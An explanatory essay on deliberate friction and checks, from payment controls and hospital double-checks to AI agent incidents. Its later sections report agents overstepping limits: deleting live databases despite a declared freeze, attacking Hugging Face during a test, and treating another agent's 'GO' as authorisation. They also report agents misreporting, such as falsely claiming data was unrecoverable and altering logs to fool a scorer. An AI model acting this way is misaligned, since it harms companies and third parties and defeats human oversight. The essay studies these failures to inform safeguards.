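# Deliberate friction in AI agent workflows: can added obstacles prevent misuse and accidents?

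## What is friction in a workflow, and how could a gap between steps prevent harm?

Deliberate friction is effort, delay, cost or explanation that someone adds to a process to prevent harm. For example, a bank may hold a large transfer until the next day, and a pharmacy may keep some medicines behind the counter. Friction matters for AI because a single agent can now complete work that used to pass through several people and computer systems. The work used to stop at each handoff, at least briefly, and someone could look at it.

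An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools (running commands, sending messages, making payments) and chooses its own next step. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. A company can also use the harness to insert a stop, such as an approval prompt where a person allows or refuses one action.

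A workflow is a sequence of steps that together produce a result, whoever carries them out. Software engineers often use the word more narrowly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses it only for systems in which the programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand, and recommends gates between those steps to stop an error before later steps build on it. With an agent, the designer does not know in advance exactly where one step will end and the next begin, so it is harder to decide where to put a gate.

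A gap is the point between two steps where work stops, changes hands or moves to another system. Gaps usually bring friction, which is anything that makes a step take more effort, time, money or explanation. Much of this friction is incidental, meaning that nobody designed it as a safeguard. For example, a colleague may be at lunch, or someone may have to retype a figure because two programs do not exchange data. Deliberate friction is added for a purpose. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?*, a short glossary entry, applies the term to "speed bumps" that organisations add to workflows so that people use generative AI more responsibly. Incidental friction is easier to lose by accident because nobody has recorded its effect in a policy document.

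A check is a point where a person or program can notice a problem and stop the work. Friction and checks only partly overlap. A ten-field form slows everybody down and may detect nothing, while a program that rejects repeated invoice numbers checks every payment and delays almost none. A check can also be automated. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets out how federal agencies should guard their money in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). GAO notes that automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones because they are less susceptible to human error. So removing people from the gap between steps does not necessarily remove the check.

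The harm is misuse if someone intends it and an accident otherwise. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Its example of a possible accident is an agent that shops for groceries just after a bird flu outbreak and has to weigh the price of eggs against returning without them. The agent may well spend more than its owner would have agreed to. Misuse can also come from someone other than the agent's user, such as an outsider who sends a forged invoice to an honest company's agent.

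### Paying a new supplier

Suppose a company receives an invoice from a supplier that it has never paid before. Payment takes five steps, and three employees share them:

1. The accounts clerk reads the invoice.
2. The records clerk creates a supplier record, including the bank account.
3. The accounts clerk matches the invoice to an order.
4. The manager approves the payment.
5. The accounts clerk pays, in a batch that goes out every Friday.

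The work changes hands at each of the four gaps, an arrangement accountants call segregation of duties. *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a guide for local governments from the Washington State Auditor's Office, proposes a similar arrangement for a small accounts department, in which one clerk processes invoices and prepares payments, a second adds suppliers, a third audits, and a fourth person authorises. According to the guide, a clerk who can both process payments and create suppliers can invent a company, enter a personal bank account and pay it. The clerk could also change the bank details of a real supplier.

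Other rulebooks are stricter in tone. The University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual* says the same employee should never issue the order, match the paperwork and authorise payment. The Arizona General Accounting Office's *State of Arizona Accounting Manual* (2015) forbids giving any one person complete access to the process, which includes supplier set-up, changes of bank details, data entry, approval and reconciliation. It also advises against giving approval to the immediate supervisor of the people who enter the data. This rule concerns independence, since one person can pressure the other even when the two tasks are separated.

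Now the company gives all five steps to one agent with access to the mailbox, the supplier database and the bank. The agent can finish in about a minute. An employee with the same permissions would breach the Arizona manual.

A company does not have to go that far. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) sketches an invoice agent that extracts the data, compares the invoice with the order and goods receipt, and drafts a payment proposal, but cannot change supplier records or release money above a threshold. That design keeps two of the gaps as deliberate friction.

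Firms have an economic reason to close the gaps between steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that saves time by having AI do a run of consecutive steps, called a chain, without stopping between them. A worker verifies only the output of the last step. Checking a long chain takes no longer than checking a short one, so the only drawback of adding a step is a lower chance that the whole chain succeeds. If the steps succeed independently, that chance is the product of their separate chances. In one worked example, the AI's success rates on three steps are 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9, so an attempt at the whole chain works only about one time in four. Even so, the chain takes 15.6 units of working time, against 35.4 if a person does the first two steps.

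The model has a limitation when applied to payments. The worker repeats the attempt until it succeeds, which assumes that the final check catches every failure. The model therefore doesn't account for the harm from a faulty payment that passes the check, though auditors worry about such payments.

### Five things a gap can do

**Raise effort.** Before adding a supplier, the records clerk asks for a company registration, a tax form and a telephone number to call back. An honest supplier has these ready. An impostor must forge or obtain them, and may decide that the money is not worth the effort. The added effort therefore mainly deters people who intend harm. Making crime harder is a central method of situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by changing the setting instead of the offender. Added effort does little to prevent honest mistakes, though it occasionally prompts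 a second thought, and it can cause more of them because every extra field is another place to mistype.

**Adding delay** leaves time to catch a problem before a step takes effect. If a manager approves a payment on Monday and it goes out on Friday, the goods may fail to arrive in between, or the clerk may remember paying the same invoice in March. Delay works well against honest mistakes because nobody is hiding them. It is less reliable against fraud, since a fraudster can wait until Friday and runs a risk only if someone is likely to learn something in the meantime. Delay is most valuable before a step that nobody can undo. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, name irreversibility as one of the properties that distinguish an agent's errors from a chatbot's: a reader can discard a wrong answer, but a payment has left the account and later steps may already depend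 on it.

**A gap lets a second person check the work.** The manager can see that an invoice is for 48,000 dollars when the order was for 4,800. Review helps against both accidents and misuse, but it catches accidents more easily. Mistakes are usually visible, while someone committing fraud prepares the documents to satisfy the reviewer. Part of the effect on misuse comes before any review, because controls that make detection and prosecution more likely can also deter fraud, as GAO points out.

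**A gap can require another person's skill or consent.** Only the records clerk has permission to add a supplier, so an accounts clerk who wants to pay an invented company must deceive or recruit her. Many people who would steal alone would not dare to ask, so her role can deter fraud even if she would never have spotted it on paper. This works mainly against misuse, and its known limit is collusion. GAO says that segregation of duties cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls, because two or more employees may act together. Skill helps more than consent against accidents, because a tax specialist avoids errors that a generalist makes, while a routine signature stops no mistakes.

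**A gap can leave a record**, which helps against both accidents and misuse. An email asking for approval, for example, later shows who knew what. After the money has gone, people can use that record to trace a mistake and reclaim the sum. The record may also deter a would-be thief who expects to be identified.

When one agent handles the whole workflow, the first four largely disappear unless the company builds them in again. An agent does not tire of filling in forms, payments do not wait until Friday, and the same model that misread the invoice also approves it. An employee who wants to pay an invented supplier no longer has to involve the records clerk. Records can improve, because software can log every action in more detail than an office did. But according to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, the decision to go ahead tends to be missing from the log. An agent that substitutes an assumption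 for missing information typically does not record what it did not know.

### How successive checks add up

Suppose that the records clerk catches 30 percent of faulty payments, the match with the order catches 20 percent, and the manager catches 50 percent. None of these is impressive. If the checks are independent, which means that they do not share the same information, method or cause of failure, the share that gets past all three is

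0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28, or 28 percent.

Of 1,000 faulty payments, 700 get past the records clerk, 560 of those also pass the match, and 280 reach the bank. This calculation holds only if a faulty payment that gets past one check is no more likely than any other faulty payment to get past the next.

The checks can easily fail to be independent. All three employees may be relying on the same supplier record, and that record may be wrong. In the extreme case, the manager would catch everything the two weaker checks catch. Then 50 percent of faulty payments get through, which is the share that the manager's check, the best of the three, misses on its own. Removing the two weaker checks would let no more faulty payments through. If the checks were independent, removing those two would raise the number that get through from 280 to 500.

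The checks would do better than independent ones if each caught only faults that the other two miss. Their catch rates would then add up to 100 percent, and nothing would get through. The same three rates can therefore leave anywhere from zero to 500 missed payments in 1,000. A company cannot tell where it falls in that range by testing each check alone. It needs to know what share each check catches of the payments that earlier checks missed.

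This bears on an obvious remedy, having a second agent review the first. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives the example of a company that adds a reviewer for its invoice-matching agent, from the same model family and with the same connections to the company's systems. The paper gives this arrangement the lowest grade on its independence scale, the same as an agent attesting to its own work. It treats the two agents' probabilities as nearly independent, and multiplies them, only when the agents share neither vendor nor tools. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that if agents can approve one another's requests, the formal separation decays into self-approval.

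Deliberate misuse also complicates the calculation because a fraudster, unlike someone making an honest mistake, looks for a payment that all the checks will miss. An insider who knows that the manager reads only invoices above 5,000 dollars will send one for 4,900. A catch rate measured on honest errors is therefore a poor guide to how much fraud the checks will catch.

Volume matters as well. The number of faulty payments that reach the bank is the number of payments, times the share that are faulty, times the share of faulty payments that the checks miss. Suppose the three employees handle 1,000 payments a month and 4 percent are faulty. Of those 40 faulty payments, about 11 get through independent checks. Now suppose the agent handles 10,000 payments a month, only 1 percent are faulty, and the one remaining check catches half of those. Although the agent makes a quarter as many errors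 per payment, 50 faulty payments reach the bank. Its error rate would have to fall to about 0.22 percent to bring that number back to 11.

This comparison is fair only if the extra payments are new. Ten offices of three people, handling the same 10,000 payments at the old rates, would have let through 112, so the agent would be an improvement on them. The total matters most when cheap, fast processing brings in work that nobody would otherwise have done, or lets one dishonest person submit thousands of invoices. Higher volume also weakens the checks. *Larger governments struggle with segregating duties, too* (Washington State Auditor's Office, 2021) gives close monitoring of every supplier paid as the alternative to having different people handle supplier records and payments, and calls it "a daunting task when you process thousands of transactions".

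The arithmetic leaves two empirical questions. The first is whether the gaps between people caught problems that a single good check would have missed. The second is whether, if they did, restoring a gap would catch such problems again, now that the person checking the work faces the volume an agent produces and may see only the agent's own account of it.

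## Do the gaps between steps catch errors when people do the work?

The gaps between steps catch some errors, though fewer than the number of checks would suggest, and handovers also cause errors. Most of the measurements come from hospitals, where nurses normally give drugs from a written order, so an observer can compare the dose with the order and count mistakes, including those nobody on the ward noticed. Experiments on bribery give some evidence about misuse.

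### Slack and layers of defence

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the classic case for slack between steps in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He classified systems by whether their parts can affect one another in ways operators do not expect, and by how tightly they are coupled. In a tightly coupled system, such as a chemical plant, one step follows another so fast that operators have no time to work out what a gauge means and intervene. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, people can stop for a week, change the order of the work or find a substitute. Perrow thought that systems with both unexpected interactions and tight coupling would sooner or later have serious accidents, because small failures combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them.

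He also noticed that loosely coupled systems often have buffers by luck, while the designers of a tightly coupled system must put them in deliberately. The Friday payment run in the supplier example is a lucky buffer, a form of incidental friction. An office that starts paying within a minute has to decide where to add delays, and it will probably add them only for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

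Perrow's theory is hard to test because it predicts that accidents will happen but not when, and a manager can't use it to work out how much slack is enough. Perrow also didn't think more safety devices were the obvious remedy, because each device adds parts that can interact in new ways.

The psychologist James Reason gave a more hopeful account, which safety staff now call the Swiss cheese model. He pictured an organisation's defences as slices of cheese whose holes open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in every slice briefly line up. Some holes come from people at the front line, such as a nurse who picks up the wrong vial. Others come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, such as buying two drugs with nearly identical labels. In this model, a hospital can have a useless check for years without finding out, because some other layer keeps stopping the errors.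 Adding layers may help less than the model seems to suggest, because a single decision, such as understaffing a ward, can open holes in several layers at once.

### What handovers lose

Cook, Render and Woods (2000), in *Gaps in the continuity of care and progress on patient safety*, define a gap as a discontinuity in care, which may be a loss of information, a loss of momentum or an interruption. A gap between two workflow steps, by contrast, is only a place where such a discontinuity can arise. They argue that these discontinuities rarely lead to accidents because doctors, nurses and pharmacists anticipate most of them and repair the damage. For example, a nurse who receives a patient without a drug list rings the previous ward. She would probably not call this safety work, and Cook and colleagues think that neither insiders nor outsiders usually recognise it as a separate activity.

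Investigators usually find many gaps when they look back from an accident, but the same gaps exist on days when nothing goes wrong, so counting them in accident reports alone cannot establish that they caused the harm. Such a count also misses the times when staff repaired a gap before it led to an accident. If Cook and colleagues are right, a manager who removes a handover removes a place where information gets lost, but may also remove the person who used to notice that it was missing. They add that little is known about how staff find and repair the new gaps that appear when a system changes.

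Some gaps carry more risk than others. *Information gaps across care interfaces in home care and patient safety incidents* surveyed Finnish home-care staff, who reported missing information particularly where many people had to coordinate, where care changed direction quickly and where time was short. These are the staff's own reports, so they indicate where staff see problems but don't measure how often harm occurs.

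The best-known study of handovers is I-PASS, reported in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014). It covered nine children's units in the United States and Canada, none of which had a standard procedure for handing patients from one junior doctor to the next. The researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing a procedure, then counted for another six months at the same time of year as the first count. Under the new procedure, the outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists the tasks still to do, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then restates the plan. The hospitals also ran workshops, put up posters, and had senior doctors observe handovers and give feedback.

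Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. The spoken handover took 2.4 minutes per patient before the change and 2.5 minutes afterwards, so the hospitals got this improvement by changing the content of the handover without making it noticeably longer.

The study has no parallel control group, and the nurses who gathered the data knew which period they were in. A false result is less likely because the doctors who classified each incident did not know the period, and because unpreventable harm stayed about the same (3.0 and 2.8 events per 100 admissions), as it should if only the handovers had improved. Still, errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, although written and spoken handovers improved at all nine. Medication errors, the largest category, barely changed.

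All the hospitals in the study used handovers, so the study can't measure how many errors the handovers themselves caused. We can only infer their effect indirectly. If better content in the same two and a half minutes prevents errors, the earlier handovers were letting those errors arise or go uncaught, which makes an unstructured handover a poor model for a safeguard.

### Two nurses and one drug

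Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug, especially a dangerous one, before the first nurse gives it. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order and works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says "this is five milligrams of morphine, can you check it?" and the second looks for five milligrams of morphine.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched for every quantitative study of double-checking in hospitals up to October 2018. They kept 13 of 818 articles and rated three of those as good. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant difference, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule. No study measured harm to patients. Several relied on staff to report their own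 mistakes, which misses most of them. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say that two checks are better than one.

In the good study without a significant result, Douglass and colleagues (2018) had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treat a simulated patient, and planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Under a double-check rule, only 33 percent of pairs caught the wrong dose, but that was more than the 9 percent who caught it under a single-check rule. For the wrong drug, the figures were 100 and 54 percent. Pairs who checked independently caught both errors more often than pairs who primed each other. These differences are large, but they come from very few pairs. The two groups also handled different drugs (insulin and the sedative midazolam), and nurses may be warier of insulin.

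*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) was a much larger study of nurses on real shifts. Trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and recorded what each nurse gave and how the second check went. A reviewer who did not know about the checks then compared each dose with the patient's records.

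| Doses | Checked by a second nurse | Of these, independently | Errors per 100 doses, second check | Errors per 100 doses, no complete second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second check required (3,563) | 3,332 | 36 | 72 | 71 |
| Second check optional (1,577) | 416 | 7 | 29 | 37 |

Nurses nearly always did a second check when the hospital required one, and an audit of the signatures would have shown more than 90 percent compliance. But the required checks made no measurable difference. The hospital's policy explicitly required them to be independent and included a flow chart, yet only 1 percent were.

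Optional checks were associated with fewer errors, and after adjustment for the nurse, the patient and the circumstances, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower. Almost all of these checks were primed too, so independence cannot explain the difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask for a check. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that nurses ask when they judge that a check is warranted, in which case the second nurse would be answering a real question instead of following a routine. The nurses who ask may also be more careful in general. An observational study cannot settle that, but the result counts against the view that a primed check is always worthless.

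Each check also took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The researchers estimated that this cost one hospital about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year, not counting the time spent looking for a second nurse. A hospital could spend that money on other safeguards, such as electronic medication systems, which reduced errors modestly but significantly in two Australian studies cited in a later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*.

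The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which advises hospitals on drug errors, defended the practice in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. It accepted that good studies are scarce, but argued that two people working separately are less likely to make the same mistake, while a hint can lead both to the same wrong answer. It recommended independent checks for selected drugs and patients. The Sydney results do not refute this, since under 1 percent of the doses observed were checked independently, but they raise doubt about whether a busy ward can do independent checks at all. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles, and warns that a completed record does not prove that anyone checked independently.

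A second check can fail entirely under pressure. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers watched teams treat a simulated child in an emergency. They identified 29 errors made before two nurses checked the drug, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but missed the error.

### An obstacle that doctors could hardly avoid

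If people go through a check without paying attention, a designer may want to make it harder to get past. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia, using two drugs that doctors should rarely combine. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding more likely in patients who also take the blood thinner warfarin. Hospital software commonly warns about such pairs, but doctors see so many warnings that they override most of them.

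The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In one, a pharmacist intervened, as was already the practice. In the other, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes the method of certifying as deliberately inconvenient. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts with the block (57 percent) and 20 of 148 without it (14 percent).

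The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. In the group with the block, two patients had received the antibiotic late, and two others had received warfarin late when they needed it immediately. None were harmed. The board had at first refused to approve the study because the block seemed so obviously effective that withholding it from some patients would be unfair.

Four delays in 194 alerts is about one in fifty. The trial did not measure bleeding, so we can't tell whether the block prevented enough bleeds to justify those delays. Penn Medicine notes that some patients, including some with HIV, should receive both drugs, so a perfect system would not stop every order. The software flagged a combination that is dangerous in general, but it had no way to identify the exceptions. An obstacle like that will delay justified orders along with mistaken ones, and the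 harder it is to avoid, the longer the delay. Friction this strong clearly changes behaviour without by itself improving judgement.

### When the second person can join in

Nurses and doctors are nearly always trying to get the dose right, but when someone wants to steal, a second person may join in. Companies and governments commonly rely on the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to agree before a decision takes effect. When Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, added this requirement to a standard laboratory game about corruption, corrupt behaviour increased.

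Other experiments suggest why. Pairs who would gain equally from a lie were more dishonest than people doing a comparable task alone, and dishonesty fell when the partners' profits were not aligned. In another set of games, players were more willing to take part in bribery, which needs two people, than in embezzlement with the same payoffs, which needs one. The researcher attributes this to shared responsibility, which leaves neither person feeling fully to blame. Repetition may also matter. When experimenters put the extra person on the briber's side, bribes did not change in a one-off game but fell in a repeated one.

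These results are some evidence against the idea that a thief who needs a colleague's consent will be afraid to ask. But the experimenter assigns the partners in these games. An accounts clerk who wants to pay an invented supplier has to find a willing colleague, and the first one she approaches may report her. The games leave out most of that risk, so they probably understate how much the need for an accomplice deters theft. They are better evidence of what happens when two people already trust each other and both stand to gain.

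A second person has a different effect when they monitor the deal from outside, rather than helping to make the decision as in Schikora's study. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, ran an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. In some rounds, a monitor might detect, report and penalise a bribe. Bribery fell substantially when the monitor was present, and the researchers attribute the fall to the players' expectation that the monitor would expose them.

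Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, examined the demand for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and argued that adding guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons. First, extra guards can introduce a shared point of failure, such as an insider who helps the attackers. If one guard in a hundred is disloyal, a team of ten has nearly a 10 percent chance of including at least one disloyal guard. Second, even honest guards may shirk because they assume a colleague is watching. Third, managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

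Shirking can cancel the benefit of a second checker. If one reviewer catches half of all errors, two equally good reviewers working independently would catch three quarters. But if each makes less effort and catches only 29 percent, together they catch about half, no more than one attentive reviewer would.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards affect one another's performance, so adding guards is not like adding spare parts to a machine. He thought this applied to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the argument in a computer simulation that added guards to a simple security system. Shared failures did make security worse as the number of guards grew. Shirking wasted effort and aggravated the shared failures, while the third mechanism,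 overconfidence, did not cause the system to backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they show that Sagan's argument is coherent but not how often real guards behave this way. The hospital studies give some support on shirking, as Westbrook and colleagues cite diffused responsibility as one reason two nurses may do no better than one.

### What turns a gap into a check

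A gap prevents harm when the person who takes over the work can notice a problem and act on it. Their ability to do so depends on four conditions, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Safety guides stress independence more than any other condition, but hospitals rarely achieve it. In the payments office, a manager who hears "it's the usual invoice, all matched" before she looks is already less useful as a reviewer. The direct evidence from medicine is the small simulation by Douglass and colleagues. To prevent misuse, reviewers also need independent interests, because a reviewer who shares the profit is an accomplice. The bribery experiments support this more firmly than the medical studies support independent reading.

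The reviewer also needs information that the previous person lacked or did not use. For example, a call to the supplier's known telephone number can reveal that the bank details are false, even if the invoice is a careful forgery. The I-PASS procedure instead made sure that the incoming doctor received enough information to recognise when a patient was not progressing as planned. The Philadelphia block gave doctors a general warning but no new facts about the patient.

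A reviewer in a hurry cannot notice much. In Sydney, nurses did required double-checks more often at weekends, possibly because they were less busy and easier to find. But a longer pause is not automatically safer. I-PASS reduced errors with almost no extra time, and in Philadelphia the delay itself was the danger. Reviewers need enough time to look at the new information, and waiting longer helps only if more information is likely to arrive.

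Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to stop the work, in practice as well as on paper. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, the second nurse falsely reassured some nurses who voiced a concern and rushed others. A junior employee may likewise have the formal right to refuse a payment but never use it against a senior manager. The monitor in the bribery experiment could impose a penalty, and players changed their behaviour because they expected it.

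None of these studies varied all four conditions in one workflow, so nobody can say which matters most or whether one can make up for another. The four conditions do explain why the same approval step can catch errors in one office and be a formality in another. The step works as a check when a manager opens the order herself, compares it with the invoice and can hold the payment until Friday. If she instead receives sixty invoices already matched to their orders, five minutes before the bank's deadline and with a note that the supplier is waiting, she still signs each one but is unlikely to notice that an invoice for 48,000 dollars should have been for 4,800.

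## What happens to accidents when one agent carries out every step?

An agent that carries out every step avoids some errors that people make when they copy figures or hand work over. But its own mistakes can reach a live system within seconds, before anyone has a reason to look. The best-documented accidents of 2025 and 2026 share four features: a wrong assumption early on, credentials that allow far more than the task needs, an action that is hard to undo, and discovery only afterwards.

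### How a small mistake grows

Suppose one agent now runs the payments office. An invoice arrives from Harlow Print, a new supplier. The database already lists Harlow Printing, an unrelated firm, and the agent treats the two as one company that has changed its name and its bank. A person could easily make the same mistake, and the office has not yet lost any money.

Because the agent can also edit supplier records, it replaces Harlow Printing's bank details with Harlow Print's. In the three-person office, the accounts clerk would have had to ask the records clerk for that change, who would have telephoned the supplier first. The agent then approves the invoice and pays at once, without waiting for Friday. This payment is correct, since Harlow Print did the work. But when Harlow Printing sends its next invoice, the agent pays the wrong firm. Checks against the supplier record miss the mistake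 because the record is wrong. The company finds out weeks later, when Harlow Printing asks for its money.

In Perrow's terms, the process has become tightly coupled. A narrower permission or a phone call could have contained the mistake, even if the agent were no better at reading names.

### Knight Capital in 2012

Fast software caused accidents like this long before AI agents. Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, described the causes in a 2013 order. A technician installing new trading software on eight servers missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using years before, and the new software reused the setting that switched that function on. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders for shares that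 customers had already received. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades.

Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to review an installation, and no second technician reviewed this one. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once the losses began, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse.

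The useful time to intervene was therefore before the market opened, when someone could have compared the eight servers without time pressure. People did intervene during the 45 minutes, but they did not know the cause. Reviewing an agent's work beforehand is harder because an agent chooses its commands as it goes, whereas Knight's software followed fixed instructions that a technician could have inspected.

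### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote and ran the code. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

The first missing safeguard was a separation between testing and live use. Software teams commonly test changes on a separate copy and release them to customers later, often after another person approves them. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's team never imagined that the test and live versions shared one database. People made this early mistake, and it gave the agent access to live data whenever it was only supposed to be experimenting.

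Lemkin had also declared a freeze, a period in which nobody changes the system, and repeated it to the agent eleven times in capital letters. In a conventional team, an administrator could enforce a freeze by withdrawing permission to make changes. Replit offered no way to do that, so the freeze was only a request. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent later wrote that it had panicked, but an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

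The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. A separate database administrator would have known about the backups, whereas Lemkin was relying on the agent that had caused the damage to assess it. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for testing and live use, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. The new databases restore the missing separation between testing and live use, but SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

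A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, even though the company had a separate test environment. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the test environment. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent had an access token, a kind of password for programs, whose broad permissions also covered the live system. An employee without that token would have had to ask someone for access.

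The agent used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, so one command removed both. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

Railway already had deliberate friction that would have made this deletion reversible. Customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo it. But the same deletion through Railway's API, its interface for programs, took effect immediately and without confirmation. In a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab notes that the company had built its protections into the places where people click, while agents tend to use the API. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

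PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision. The evidence partly supports him, because the delay would also have limited the damage from a careless employee. It would not have prevented the agent's mistake, and PocketOS might still have been offline for hours before anyone reversed the deletion.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. No person intended the harm, so the break-in counts here as an accident, although some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

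*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. Two staff members of METR, an evaluation organisation, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

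The agents were acting on a false assumption about how OpenAI would score them. Many had tasks that they could not solve in the intended way. They could get the answers by cheating, but reasoned that the automatic scorer would check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), so the attack could not have improved their scores. An employee with an impossible task can usually go back to whoever set it, but these agents had no equivalent option, and they rarely gave up. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

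The agents sometimes paused and consulted one another. One reasoned that it should not damage a real company's systems and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. This resembled a second person's approval, but the approving agent had no authority to give it and was pursuing the same goal. Other agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. The attack continued because other agents could proceed without them.

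OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. OpenAI lists them in its technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance of the board was still not apparent to the leaders who handled the July alert |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym test, who were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
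| 5 July | An alert led responders to evidence that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Staff took the service offline and closed the known routes, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents set up a new message board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the first sighting. Speed alone therefore cannot explain why nobody stopped them. More than once, people looked at a warning and had time to end the test, but what one team had seen did not reach the people making a later decision. This was an ordinary handover failure between humans, the kind the I-PASS hospitals tried to prevent.

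OpenAI also had software that reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, but did not run it on these tests. After the incident, when it already knew what to look for, OpenAI estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the earlier warnings or the safeguards, so the evidence on both comes from OpenAI itself.

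The investigation also raises doubts about logging, the one function of a gap that seemed likely to improve with agents. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, agents had made the log show a false result or a different command from the one they ran. These cases were small trials in which the agents were trying to fool the scorer, but a company still cannot reliably reconstruct an accident from a log that the agent can alter. The investigators also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

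### A reviewer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident later that month. It gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

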